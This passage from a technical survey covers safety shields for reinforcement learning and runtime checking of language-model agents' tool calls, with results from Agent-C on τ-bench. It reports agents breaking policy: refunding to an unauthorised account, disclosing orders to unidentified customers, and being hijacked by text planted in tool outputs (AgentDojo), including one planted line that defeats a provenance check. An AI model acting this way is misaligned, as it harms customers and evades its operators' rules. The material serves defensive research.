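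Heck and colleagues show that the guarantee breaks if the program adds a choice as soon as it verifies that permitting it is safe, rather than making the agent wait. Their example is again the two rooms, with an agent that prefers the bad exit in both.

Suppose chance sends the agent to room A. The program checks the bad exit there, calculates a worst-case violation probability of 0.5 and permits the exit. If chance had sent the agent to room B, the program would have done the same with the bad exit there. The agent therefore takes a bad exit in either case, and the overall violation probability is 1.

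Each of the two enlarged shields is safe on its own. The mistake is to let chance decide which one to use after the agent has reached a room. When the program updates the shield only between episodes, the shield is fixed before chance picks a room. It can permit the bad exit in A or in B, and about half of all episodes will lead to the other room.

### What the shields permitted in tests

Heck and colleagues tested their shields in four simulated environments: the slippery grid with a pit, a power-management task, and a smaller and a larger drone-delivery task. In each, they used a greedy agent trained only for reward, a timid agent trained to prefer safe choices, and an agent that chose at random. They set three limits for each environment, which gave 36 combinations of environment, agent and limit.

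The table shows the results for the greedy agent with a limit of 20%. The first number in each cell is the probability of a violation, and the second is the share of the agent's choices that the shield permitted. The "log" shield learned from a million steps of recorded behaviour, and the "online" shield grew between episodes.

| Environment | No shield | Safest actions only | Additive δ-shield | Online | Log | Log, without history |
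|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery grid | 13% | 0%, 2% | 13%, 74% | 13%, 94% | 13%, 97% | 13%, 74% |
| Power management | 48% | 0%, 77% | 48%, 100% | 6%, 87% | 10%, 91% | 16%, 92% |
| Smaller drone task | 24% | 0%, 21% | 24%, 100% | 16%, 54% | 20%, 66% | 5%, 24% |
| Larger drone task | 91% | 0%, 16% | 14%, 92% | 20%, 73% | 20%, 74% | 0%, 16% |

In two of these four cases, the additive δ-shield blocked nothing and exceeded the limit. Overall, it exceeded the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations. But in the larger drone task, it was more permissive than the new shields and had fewer violations. A designer can't know in advance which outcome to expect, and Heck and colleagues also describe δ as hard to tune.

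The online and log shields stayed within the limit and usually permitted far more than the shield that allows only the safest actions. On the slippery grid, the greedy agent was already safe, so all of the shields' remaining interference was unnecessary for that agent. Some unnecessary interference is expected, given the impossibility theorem. The online shield permitted only slightly less than the log shield in most cases, so a designer doesn't need to collect a log first.

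The pessimistic shield was of little practical use because it permitted almost exactly the same choices as the safest-actions shield. The optimistic shield was dangerous with agents that randomize. In the larger drone task, with a limit of 1%, it permitted practically everything the random agent tried, and about 78% of the simulated runs ended in a violation. This happened because each particular path soon becomes very improbable when an agent chooses at random, so new risks on that path add almost nothing to the total in the formula for incurred risk.

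With a random agent in the smaller drone task, the log shield permitted no more of the agent's choices than the safest-actions shield did, even with a limit of 20%. This is probably because a random agent rarely repeats a long history, so most of what the shield learns about one run never applies to another.

The new shields need more computation. In the smaller drone task, the online shield handled about 700 decisions per second and used about 430 megabytes of extra memory, while the safest-actions shield handled 2,700 per second and used 2 megabytes. Both are fast enough for an agent that decides a few times per second. In most cases, the log shield came close to its highest share of permitted choices with 40,000 examples. All four models were small by the standards of real applications, and the largest had about 87,000 states.

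### The cost of ignoring history

A designer can build a memoryless shield in the same way, adding permitted choices to states instead of histories. Unlike the δ-shield, it still keeps every policy within the limit, because the program checks the worst case after each addition. However, once the shield permits a risky choice in a state, the agent can make that choice on every visit, whatever risks it has already taken.

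For the drone with a limit of 0.2, a memoryless shield can permit a certain shortcut at one of the buildings but not at both. If it permits the shortcut at the first building, it has to block the one at the second, even if the drone took the detour at the first. A shield with memory can let the drone take either shortcut.

In the smaller drone task in the table, the share of permitted choices was 66% with memory and 24% without it. In the larger task, the share was 74% with memory and 16% without it, which is no better than permitting only the safest actions.

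In the power-management task, the memoryless shield did slightly better than the one with memory. With the random agent and a limit of 20%, it permitted almost every choice, compared with 84% for the log shield, and the violation probability was 13%. A memoryless shield needs only one example to permit a choice in a state after every history, while a shield with memory has to learn about each history separately. The memoryless shield also needed only 27 megabytes of memory in this task, instead of 391.

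Heck and colleagues outline a compromise in which the shield considers only the last n steps. It would learn faster than a shield with full memory while still distinguishing some histories. For the drone, a window of one step would be enough to cover the first shortcut. On a longer flight, a short window would leave out early risks, so the shield would have to assume the worst about them. Heck and colleagues leave testing the idea to future work.

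## Guarantees when the environment's behaviour is unknown

A shield's guarantee depends on a model of what the agent's actions can lead to, but a learning agent usually starts without one.

If a shield is built from outcome probabilities estimated from data, its safety proof applies to the estimated environment, which may differ from the real one. Suppose a drone has flown a shortcut ten times without crashing. The estimated crash probability is zero, so the shield permits the shortcut. But if the true probability is 20%, ten flights without a crash would still happen 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11% of the time.

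Two methods from 2026 address this problem. Robust shielding guards against the worst probabilities consistent with the data. RECREG lets the agent pursue its task as long as a backup policy could still keep it safe.

### From samples to ranges

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace each unknown probability with a range that very likely contains it. They use a standard statistical method, the Clopper-Pearson interval. For an outcome that never occurred in N tries, the range goes from 0 to

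1 − (τ/2)^(1/N),

where τ is the accepted chance that the range misses the true value. All the ranges have to be correct at once, so if the accepted chance of any error is 5% and there are 1,000 unknown probabilities, each range gets τ = 0.05/1,000.

| Tries without a crash | Highest plausible crash probability, one unknown | The same, 1,000 unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31% | 65% |
| 100 | 3.6% | 10% |
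| 1,000 | 0.37% | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.04% | 0.11% |

With enough data, having 1,000 unknowns instead of one makes the ranges only about three times as wide. For outcomes that do occur now and then, the ranges shrink more slowly, and making them ten times narrower takes about 100 times as much data.

No number of tries can prove that an outcome is impossible. The designer therefore has to know which transitions can occur, or assume a minimum probability for every possible transition. If the minimum is 1% and an action leads to the same state in all of 368 tries, the designer can be 95% confident that this one action has no other outcome. With a minimum of 0.1%, this takes 3,688 tries. Assuming such a minimum also makes the two-lever problem learnable.

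### Guarding against the worst case

The ranges turn the environment into a game in which the agent picks actions and an opponent picks probabilities from the ranges. For each pair of environment state and monitor state, a program calculates an upper bound on the probability of violation that the agent can guarantee whatever the opponent picks.

The shield then gives the agent a risk allowance, which starts at the limit ν. Before each step, the agent chooses an action, or a random mixture of actions, and assigns an allowance to every possible next state. Each allowance must be at least the risk calculated for that state. The average of the new allowances, under the worst probabilities in the ranges, must not exceed the current one. ProbShield, an earlier method published by Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall in 2025, divided the allowance in the same way for environments with known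 probabilities.

Suppose the limit is 5%, the drone could take a risk-free detour, and the crash probability of the shortcut is the only unknown. After ten clean flights, the worst-case crash probability is 31%, so the drone may take the shortcut with probability at most 0.05/0.31, or about 16%. After 72 clean flights, the worst case falls below 5%, and the drone may always take the shortcut. A shield built from simple estimates would have allowed that after one clean flight.

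Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield is sound and optimal. "Sound" means that every policy the shield permits stays within the limit for all probabilities in the ranges. "Optimal" means that for every policy that is safe in this sense, the shield permits one that earns at least as much reward, or at most slightly less if the program only approximates the risk. This does not contradict the impossibility theorem for probability limits, because dividing the allowance forces the agent to reveal part of its plan.

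The shield is optimal only relative to the ranges, and a drone with little data may have to avoid a shortcut that is in fact harmless. For a finite environment with known possible transitions and a total reward between −B and B, the agent loses at most

2B · ηH / (κ + ηH)

compared with the best safe policy in the true environment, if the risk calculation is exact. Here η is the largest possible error in the probability of any set of outcomes, H bounds the average time until the rule is either broken or permanently safe, and κ is the margin by which some policy beats the limit even in the worst case. With H = 50, κ = 0.05 and η = 0.001, the bound is B, which is too large to be of much use. With η = 0.0001, it falls to 0.18B.

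### Tests of robust shields

The tests used two variants each of a streaming buffer, a grid with bombs and a Pacman game. The program drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state-action pair, with a target of 95% overall confidence. With few samples, the ranges were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the limit, as in a slippery version of Pacman. Wherever a robust shield existed, the agents stayed within the limit. Their rewards were low at first and came close to those of agents with a fully known model as the number of samples grew.

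Shields built from simple estimates often led to high rewards but frequently exceeded the limit with small and moderate samples. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, though, and a policy that breaks the rule in 5% of episodes has a 46% chance of completing 15 without a violation. The results average over training and three runs, but the proof is still the better evidence that robust shields are safe.

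### A backup policy that can take over

RECREG, by Goodall and Belardinelli, trains two policies at once. The task policy maximizes reward. The backup policy minimizes the probability of ever breaking the rule, and a late violation counts as much as an early one. Each step goes as follows:

1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. A program estimates the probability of a violation if the agent takes this action and the backup policy makes every later decision.
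3. If the estimate is below the budget for this step, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses.

For the car near the cliff, a good backup policy is to brake. The car may accelerate as long as braking from the next moment onward would still stop it in time. An earlier method, Recovery RL, evaluated actions by what the combined agent would do afterwards. According to Goodall and Belardinelli, this can block more actions than necessary, because the combined agent may be less safe than the backup alone.

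When the program rejects an action, the task policy records a value of zero for it. This discourages unsafe proposals only if rewards are never negative. In one test, the agent receives a reward of −1 each time it fills a streaming buffer quickly, so rejected actions can have higher values than permitted ones. The backup policy can still take over in this test, but the proof that the task policy converges doesn't cover this case.

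### Dividing the risk among the steps

The budgets b₀, b₁, b₂, … must satisfy

b₀ + b₁ + b₂ + … ≤ ν.

In an episode of T steps, each step can get ν/T. For a task without end, one option is bₜ = 6ν/(π²(t + 1)²), which sums to ν over all steps from t = 0. With ν = 5%, the first step gets about 3% and the tenth about 0.03%.

Goodall and Belardinelli state that the probability of a violation then stays within ν for any task policy, provided that the backup policy alone would stay within ν from the start. But these conditions aren't quite enough. Suppose ν is 10%, take-off fails in 9% of flights whatever the drone does, and the only later decision is between a shortcut with a 4% crash risk and a risk-free detour. Both steps have a budget of 5%. The program rejects any proposed take-off because 9% exceeds the budget, so the backup policy takes off instead, with the same risk. The program then permits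 the shortcut because 4% is within the budget. The total risk is 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.04, or about 12.6%.

The budgets limit only the risk that the task policy adds to the backup policy's own risk. The designer can correct the rule by requiring that the backup policy's risk from the start plus the sum of the budgets be at most ν. This works because the backup policy's actions leave its own violation probability unchanged on average, and each permitted task action raises it by at most bₜ. If the backup policy has no risk from the start, the original rule is enough.

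Equal budgets also tend to be too strict, because the program counts unavoidable future risk at every step. In the earlier drone example, the limit is 20%, each of the two shortcuts has a 10% risk, and the landing fails 10% of the time. Splitting the limit equally over three steps gives each step a budget of 6.7%. The landing risk alone exceeds this, so the program never lets the task policy choose an action.

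Goodall and Belardinelli suggest keeping a running budget instead, subtracting only each action's immediate risk and dividing the remainder by the probability of surviving that action. The program permits the first shortcut because its total risk of 19% is below 20%. The shortcut's immediate risk is 10%, which leaves a budget of (0.2 − 0.1)/0.9, or about 11%. The second shortcut also has a total risk of 19%, so the program rejects it, but the detour's 10% fits. The drone can therefore take one shortcut but not both, which is what the 20% limit allows.

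The theorem doesn't cover this running budget, because the successive budgets can add up to more than ν. The running budget can also fail when the level of danger depends on chance. Suppose the wind carries the drone with equal probability into a storm, where it crashes 38% of the time whatever it does, or into calm air, so that the unavoidable risk is 19%. In calm air the budget is still 20%, so the task policy may take a 19% risk there, for a total of 0.5 × 0.38 + 0.5 × 0.19 = 28.5%. ProbShield and robust shields prevent this by making the agent divide its allowance between the storm and the calm air in advance.

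### Three ways to estimate the risk

RECREG can run in three modes, depending on what the designer knows:

- In exact mode, the designer supplies the transition probabilities, and the program calculates each action's risk from them. Only the rewards are unknown.
- In model-based mode, the program estimates the probabilities by counting what happened after each action, then calculates the risk from these estimates.
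- In model-free mode, the agent learns the risk of each action directly from experience, much as Q-learning learns rewards.

The estimates cover only the next H steps. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore assume that if an action's total risk reaches the step's budget, its risk within H steps does too. This assumption is reasonable for a car that can no longer stop, since it will soon hit the obstacle. It is harder to satisfy for dangers that build up slowly. If a machine has a one-in-a-million chance of failing at each step, its risk of failure takes about 10,000 steps to reach 1%, and an estimate over 20 steps would put it at 0.002%. Designers can increase H until the agent is safe enough, but they then learn from violations that H was too small.

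In model-based mode, the guarantee requires the agent to have tried every action in every state at least

C · (H/e)² · |S| · log(|S||A|/δ)

times. C is an unspecified constant, e is the accepted error in the risk estimate, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the accepted chance of a bad model. The error e must be smaller than the step's budget. The monitor's states don't enter the formula, because its transitions are already known.

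For a streaming buffer with 20 levels and two actions, with H = 5, e = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives C × (5/0.01)² × 20 × log(4,000), or about 41 million × C.

| Change to the example | Tries needed for each state and action |
|---|---|
| none | 41 million × C |
| δ = 0.001 | 53 million × C |
| 40 levels | 90 million × C |
| H = 10 | 166 million × C |
| e = 0.001 | 4.1 billion × C |

Raising the confidence level takes few extra tries, but lowering the limit per step takes many more. If the designer divides the same total limit among ten times as many steps, e has to shrink about tenfold and the agent needs 100 times as many tries. Robust shielding has no such threshold because its ranges adapt to the data, so it permits fewer actions when there is too little data.

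The two methods therefore provide their guarantees at different times:

| Method | From the first step of training | After enough data | Only in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust shielding | The risk limit, at the chosen confidence, because the data come first | A bound on lost reward | The best reward of any safe policy |
| RECREG, exact | The risk limit | nothing further | The best reward the step budgets allow |
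| RECREG, model-based | nothing | The risk limit, with high confidence | The best reward the step budgets allow |
| RECREG, model-free | nothing | nothing for any stated amount of data | The risk limit and the best reward the step budgets allow |

The RECREG entries about the risk limit assume the corrected budget rule. The convergence proof also assumes that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, which an effective shield prevents for dangerous actions.

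### RECREG in small environments

Goodall and Belardinelli tested the model-free and model-based modes on nine tasks, with ten runs each. The table shows the percentage of episodes without a violation at the end of training:

| Task | Required | Model-free | Model-based | Q-learning without constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming buffer | 96 | 96.1 | 98.5 | 0 |
| Bridge over lava | 95 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 36.8 |
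| Bridge, second version | 99 | 99.5 | 98.5 | 98.6 |
| Small grid, avoid B cells | 95 | 99.6 | 98.0 | 0 |
| Small grid, stay one more step at B | 95 | 99.6 | 99.3 | 7.6 |
| Large grid, avoid B cells | 99 | 98.0 | 98.6 | 0 |
| Large grid, stay one more step at B | 99 | 97.8 | 96.7 | 0 |
| Large grid, reach M within ten steps of B | 99 | 97.9 | 99.6 | 0 |
| Pacman | 99 | 89.4 | 98.4 | 39.6 |

Each mode reached the required level in five of the nine tasks. The appendix gives a lower requirement of 97.5% for the large grid, and with that requirement the model-free mode succeeded in eight tasks and the model-based mode in six. Q-learning with a fixed penalty for violations did about as well on the first bridge and the small grid, but it was safe in only 88% to 95% of episodes on the large grid.

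In Pacman, the agent did best when it knew the model. In this exact mode, it was safe in 99.7% of episodes and almost always collected the food. In model-free mode, it collected the food in about 91% of episodes but was much less safe. In model-based mode, it was safe in 98.4% of episodes, but mostly because it gave up on the task, collecting the food in only about 6%.

The exact mode also earned more than ProbShield in all four environments where Goodall and Belardinelli compared them:

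| Task | Required safety | RECREG: reward, safety | ProbShield: reward, safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming buffer | 96% | −21.4, 95.1% | −26.0, 99.0% |
| Bridge over lava | 95% | 1.00, 100% | 0.93, 97.8% |
| Large grid, reach M within ten steps of B | 99% | 26.3, 99.7% | 19.0, 98.5% |
| Pacman | 99% | 0.995, 99.7% | 0.966, 99.3% |

Each method fell slightly short of the required level once, by no more than the measurement error. In theory, ProbShield should be able to earn at least as much reward as RECREG, because it can find the best policy under the overall limit, while RECREG must also stay within a budget at each step. But ProbShield's agent has to choose allowances as well as actions, which makes learning harder. ProbShield also learned with a neural network and RECREG with tables, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the shields.

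### Collecting data without violations

Robust shielding runs the dangerous experiments in a simulator. Before training begins, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues sample every action in every state of the simulator, which needs to cover only what is relevant to the rule. For a grid with 225 cells and five actions, 20,000 samples per cell-action pair would come to 22.5 million. The guarantee depends on the simulator's accuracy, because the ranges describe the simulator's probabilities and don't allow for differences from the real environment.

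Records of past operation are another source, but they have gaps where cautious operators avoided certain actions. If nobody has tried an action, the probability of each outcome could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, so the shield has to treat the action as possibly fatal. If the risk limit is 5% and everything else is free of risk, the shield can still let the agent try the unknown action in one episode out of 20. A designer could then rebuild the shield with the new data, but would have to divide the accepted chance of error among all versions of the shield.

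An agent can also start carefully and take more risks as it learns. Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2020), in *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints*, give the agent a rough initial belief about how its actions work and let it see the labels of nearby states. In a state it hasn't visited before, the agent looks as far ahead as it can see and may take only the action that seems safest. As it visits the state more often, it looks less far ahead and may choose among more actions.

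In a slippery grid world, the share of training episodes that ended in an unsafe state fell from 36.5% to 0%, although the agent started with an estimated slip probability of zero. Learning also took 170 episodes instead of 500, but the researchers chose the settings to suit this grid. In Pacman, the failure rate fell from 52.7% to 10.8%, so the agent still failed in thousands of its 20,000 episodes. The method reduces violations while the agent collects data, but it doesn't keep them below a chosen limit.

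### When a neural network supplies the model

Counting outcomes works only if the agent visits the same states repeatedly. For tasks with images, Goodall and Belardinelli use DreamerV3, a learning system that trains a neural network to predict what will happen next. Before each action, the program simulates 512 possible futures with this network and counts how many violate the rule. The rule's automaton labels violations in the training data, but the network has to learn which parts of the history matter.

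The theorems would still apply if the network's predictions were accurate enough, but nobody verifies that they are. The tests also abandon the budget rule. In Seaquest, every step has a budget of 1% and an episode can last 27,000 steps, so the budgets can add up to 270, far above the maximum probability of 1. Keeping the total risk within 5% would limit each step's budget to about 0.0002%. Simulating 512 futures can't measure a risk that small, because a single violation gives an estimate of about 0.2%.

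What remains is an experimental result. One Seaquest rule requires the submarine to surface only with a diver, never run out of oxygen and never get hit. The other is the earlier diver rule with its 30-step deadline. The table shows averages over five runs, with violation rates in units of 10⁻⁴:

| Method | Diver, oxygen and hits: score, violation rate | Surface within 30 steps: score, violation rate |
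|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 without constraints | 2,440, 5.3 | 2,440, 17.9 |
| DreamerV3 with adaptive penalties | 706, 9.8 | 580, 1.9 |
| Earlier shield by the same researchers | 2,350, 4.2 | 2,480, 2.0 |
| RECREG | 3,140, 4.4 | 2,700, 2.5 |

RECREG had the highest scores but not the lowest violation rates. Its advantage over the earlier shield in the second test was well within the measurement error. Even the unconstrained agent rarely violated the first rule, because avoiding hits and keeping enough oxygen are part of playing well.

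### Learning only from recorded data

Some agents learn entirely from recordings and never act during training. This avoids accidents while they learn, but they also can't discover their mistakes by trying things. Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues, in *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies*, train transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to continue recorded sequences of states, actions and rewards. They add a penalty to the training objective:

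L = αL_rule + (1 − α)L_data.

L_data measures how badly the network predicts the recordings. L_rule is the negative logarithm of the estimated probability that sequences generated by the network satisfy the temporal formula. The program estimates this probability by running the formula's automaton on the network's probabilities instead of on definite events, so training can adjust the network to raise the estimate. The formula can include liveness goals, such as reaching a target.

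They tested two kinds of transformer on a grid with bombs. A Decision Transformer predicts only actions, so it needs a separate learned model of how the environment responds. A Trajectory Transformer predicts the states as well. The table compares training without the penalty to training with the best value of α:

| Network and rule | Rule satisfied without the penalty | Rule satisfied with the penalty |
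|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer, avoid bombs | 0% | 100% |
| Decision Transformer, avoid bombs and reach a goal | 0% | 100% |
| Trajectory Transformer, avoid bombs | 35% | 50% |
| Trajectory Transformer, avoid bombs and reach a goal | 1.8% | 4.7% |

The Decision Transformer's perfect scores come from only two or three training runs, and some intermediate values of α gave unstable results for the combined rule. The Trajectory Transformer still hit a bomb in 47% of episodes under the simpler rule and in 65% under the combined one. Ansarifard and colleagues call these results preliminary and do not explain why the two networks differ. The method does not block unsafe actions when the trained agent runs, so it provides no guarantee.

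## Ordering rules for the tool calls of language-model agents

A language model produces only text, so it needs tools to act. Tools are functions that a surrounding program provides, such as `get_order_details` or `cancel_pending_order`. To call a tool, the model writes the tool's name and arguments in a fixed format. The program runs the tool and adds the output to the model's input, and the model then writes another call or a reply to the user. Each call is an action, and the calls and their outputs form the trace.

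Companies usually give language-model agents their rules in ordinary language. In τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an online shop and an airline, the shop agent's instructions require it to identify the customer by email, or by name and zip code, before doing anything else. Another rule requires refunds to go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. Under the first rule, whether an action is allowed depends on what the agent has already done, and the second rule connects a refund to an earlier purchase.

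Putting the rules in an agent's instructions does not ensure that the agent follows them. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated customer who had paid by credit card and demanded a refund to a PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send the money to PayPal even though the refund rule was in its instructions.

### Matching the customer to the order

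With propositions alone, the authentication rule would be show_order → once authenticated, which permits too much. In one of Kamath and colleagues' tests, a customer, Sophia Hernandez, correctly identifies herself, then asks to return a laptop from Ethan Thomas's order. She claims that his account is also hers and that she has forgotten her email addresses. The proposition *authenticated* is true, so the rule lets the agent open Ethan's order.

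The rule has to compare the user whom the agent identified with the owner of the order. This takes first-order logic, which adds variables and the quantifiers "for every" and "there is":

for every order o: show(o) → once authenticated(owner(o)).

A designer could avoid variables by writing a separate copy of the rule for each order. A shop with 10,000 customers and 50,000 orders would then need 60,000 propositions and 50,000 rules, and every new order would require another rule. Variables also increase the memory a monitor needs. One bit was enough for the clinic rule, but this monitor has to record everyone the agent has identified in the session, which no fixed number of bits can hold.

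### The rules of Agent-C

Kamath and colleagues' system, Agent-C, checks tool calls against such rules before they run. Its language has five basic forms. In the table, P and Q are tools, and c and d are conditions on the calls:

| Form | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Forall(P, c) | Every call to P satisfies c |
| Exists(P, c) | At least one call to P satisfies c |
| Before(P, c, Q, d) | Every call to P that satisfies c comes after a call to Q that satisfies d |
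| After(P, c, Q, d) | Every call to P that satisfies c comes before a call to Q that satisfies d |
| Seq(P, c, Q, d) | A call to P that satisfies c occurs, and a call to Q that satisfies d occurs later |

Developers can combine these forms with "and", "or" and "not". The condition d can compare the arguments of the two calls. Conditions can also refer to the outputs of earlier calls and to the current contents of the database, which Agent-C reads through functions that the tools' developers supply. The authentication rule needs the database because the trace may not show who owns an order.

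In simplified notation, the rule for looking up an order is:

Before(get_order_details(o), true, find_user_id_by_email(any), output = owner(o))

The full version also requires that the order exists and that the user search succeeded. The policy also accepts a name and zip code, so a second clause, joined by "or", covers the tool that searches by those. Agent-C translates the rule into first-order logic over the steps of the trace: for every step t at which the agent looks up an order o, there is a step t′ < t at which it searched for a user and the output was the owner of o.

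The language has no operator like "since". Its forms can require one event to come before or after another, but they can't require that nothing happens in between. For example, if the events carry no further data, every form has the same truth value on the permitted trace *login, logout, login, read, login, logout* and the forbidden trace *login, logout, read, login, logout*, so the language can't distinguish them. To enforce the clinic rule, a developer would have to supply a database function that returns whether the user is currently logged in. The τ-bench rules don't require this, because each conversation is with one customer who never logs out.

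### Checking a call before it runs

For each step, Agent-C records the tool, its arguments, the relevant database values just before the call, and the output. A proposed call goes through the following steps:

1. The model writes the tool's name and arguments, and Agent-C checks that the arguments have the right types.
2. Agent-C reads the database values that the rules need for this call.
3. It appends the call to the trace and combines the trace and the rules into one logical formula.
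4. A solver called Z3 searches for a complete trace that begins with these steps and satisfies every rule.
5. If Z3 finds one, the program runs the tool and records the output. Otherwise, Agent-C discards the call and the model has to write another.

Agent-C therefore aims to block a call exactly when no continuation of the trace could satisfy the rules. The algorithm also discards the call if Z3 doesn't reach an answer within its two-minute limit, so a slow check can block a permitted call but can't let a forbidden one through.

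Language models write text in small pieces called tokens, choosing each from a probability distribution. How a model retries a rejected call depends on whether Agent-C can access these probabilities. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, it can. Agent-C can then delete the rejected call, keep the text before it, and generate a new call with a penalty on repeating the old one. Companies with closed models don't reveal the full probabilities, so Agent-C has to send the whole prompt again and wait for a complete new call.

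Kamath and colleagues compared backtracking with repeated prompting on the open-weight model Qwen3-8B. In the shop, the model completed 42.1% of tasks with backtracking and 36.5% with repeated prompting. Backtracking discarded an average of 18 tokens per response, and repeated prompting discarded 257. Conformance was 100% with both methods because both use the same solver check to determine which calls may run.

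Repeated attempts may all fail. If a model gives permitted calls a total probability of only 5%, ten independent attempts without penalties would all fail with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. When the attempts run out, Agent-C inserts a call to a harmless tool named `emit_error`, whose message lists possible reasons for the failure. No forbidden call runs, and the model receives the message before it continues. It may then generate a permitted call, run out of attempts again or abandon the task. In the case of Sophia Hernandez, the model eventually handed the conversation to a human.

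Agent-C also checks the rules when the model tries to end the session. If an "after" rule still requires a call, Agent-C can't force the model to make it, and the session ends in an error state. Kamath and colleagues prove that every session that ends normally satisfies the rules, but their theorem doesn't cover sessions that end in an error state.

### From a request to a permitted lookup

One τ-bench customer, Aarav Anderson, wants to exchange two tea kettles from order #W4316152. He gives his name and zip code when asked. Kamath and colleagues ran this task with Qwen3-8B, which proposed the following calls:

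| Proposed call | Is there an earlier search that returned the order's owner? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `get_order_details` for #W4316152 | No | Agent-C discards the call |
| `find_user_id_by_name_zip` for Aarav Anderson, 19031 | The rule doesn't apply to this tool | The tool runs and returns his user ID |
| `get_order_details` for #W4316152 | Yes, in the previous row | The tool runs |

Nothing the agent did after the first call could have made that call acceptable, because a later search would not satisfy t′ < t. If the order had belonged to somebody else, the third call would have failed too, because the ID from the search would not have matched the order's owner.

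The agent then completed the exchange. When the same model ran with DynaGuard, a second language model that judges each call against a policy written in English, the agent immediately looked up the order and disclosed the details to a customer it hadn't identified. DynaGuard rejected many other calls, and the agent failed the task.

### Results on τ-bench

The ordinary test set has 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. Kamath and colleagues added 17 adversarial tasks in each domain, in which the customer pursues a forbidden goal, such as cancelling someone else's reservation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customer throughout, and the researchers ran the experiments three times. They counted an ordinary task as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule. They recorded harm if the agent made the malicious calls defined for an adversarial task.

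Agent-C raised overall conformance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The 77.4% and 83.7% figures match averages over all 199 tasks, including the adversarial ones. On the ordinary tasks alone, both models conformed about 86% of the time without Agent-C. With Agent-C, conformance was 100% and harm was zero in every row of the table.

| Model and domain | Conformance on ordinary tasks without Agent-C | Success without Agent-C | Success with Agent-C | Harm on adversarial tasks without Agent-C |
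|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% | 29.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% | 2.0% |

Success rose in all four rows, though only slightly for Claude in the airline domain. Some of the gain may come from how success is defined, since an unrestricted agent gets no credit for reaching the right result by a forbidden route.

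The comparison with other guards used open-weight models. AgentSpec lets developers write rules that consist of a trigger, a condition and a response, and Kamath and colleagues translated the same policies into its language. The table shows the results for Qwen3-32B, the largest of the three models they tested:

| Guard | Shop: conformance, success | Airline: conformance, success | Harm: shop, airline | Seconds per ordinary task |
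|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7%, 25.5% | 35.3%, 17.3% | 13.7%, 5.9% | 333 |
| DynaGuard | 77.1%, 9.6% | 69.4%, 17.0% | 19.6%, 0% | 494 |
| AgentSpec | 84.1%, 37.4% | 79.3%, 38.7% | 2.0%, 0% | 409 |
| Agent-C | 100%, 53.3% | 100%, 35.8% | 0%, 0% | 480 |

AgentSpec had a slightly higher success rate than Agent-C on the airline tasks, despite its violations. It also let the agent open Ethan Thomas's order in a run with the smaller Qwen3-14B. Agent-C added 44% to the running time of Qwen3-32B and increased the time Qwen3-8B took for shop tasks from 149 to 331 seconds. It raised graphics memory use for Qwen3-32B only from 67.7 to 69.7 gigabytes, whereas DynaGuard's second model raised the total to 81.4.

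### Conformance to the written formula

The 100% figure means that the calls satisfied the formulas, which may differ from the policy. For example, the policy allows refunds to "an existing gift card", but the printed formula accepts any payment ID containing "gift_card". Agent-C would therefore allow a refund to another customer's gift card, though the refund tool might reject it for other reasons. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that the guarantees of such systems hold only if the policy supplied to them is correct.

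"After" rules have a similar weakness because they can't refer to the outputs of future calls. If a rule requires a confirmation email after every refund, the agent satisfies it by calling the email tool, even if the email fails to send.

Rules can also be missing. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) checked recorded customer-service runs against a library of temporal rules, which caught about 75% of the unsafe runs. Correcting the most influential proposition raised this by only 0.3 percentage points, and the researchers attribute the remaining misses to gaps in the rules. A conformance rate also means little without the list of rules used to calculate it. In another test, 97% to 99% of Claude 3.7's successful runs broke a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. When that rule was counted, Claude completed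 no task without a violation in all four attempts, but it did so for 19% to 59% of tasks, depending on the domain, when the rule was excluded.

The trace has to record the events that the rules mention. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested rules such as "no deletion without an earlier approval" on recordings from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant text in emails and other tool outputs to hijack an agent. The recordings contain no approvals, so the rules flagged every risky action. They flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks on GPT-4o, but also 29.3% of the runs without an attack. In the banking tasks, where ordinary work involves moving money, they flagged 79.2% of the runs without an attack.

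Checking where a value, such as a payee's name, came from was better at distinguishing attacks from ordinary work. But an attacker can put text into the trace, and a single planted line defeated a simple version of this check in 94% to 99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Kekatos and colleagues fixed this by tying each value to the lookup that produced it.

### Contracts and other systems tested in 2026

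Xiao and colleagues' system, ContrAgent, grew out of an open-source program called Sponsio. Its rules are contracts, each with an assumption about the environment and a guarantee that the agent must keep as long as the assumption holds. For example, a contract might require that, as long as the approval service returns valid information, the agent makes no refund before approval and none above $42. If something goes wrong, the contract shows whether the agent or the environment was at fault.

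ContrAgent uses LTL on finite traces, without variables. To match a customer to an order, the program can store the customer's ID when identification succeeds and compare it with the order's owner when the agent asks for an order. The result is an ordinary proposition, so the memory is in the labelling function instead of the formula.

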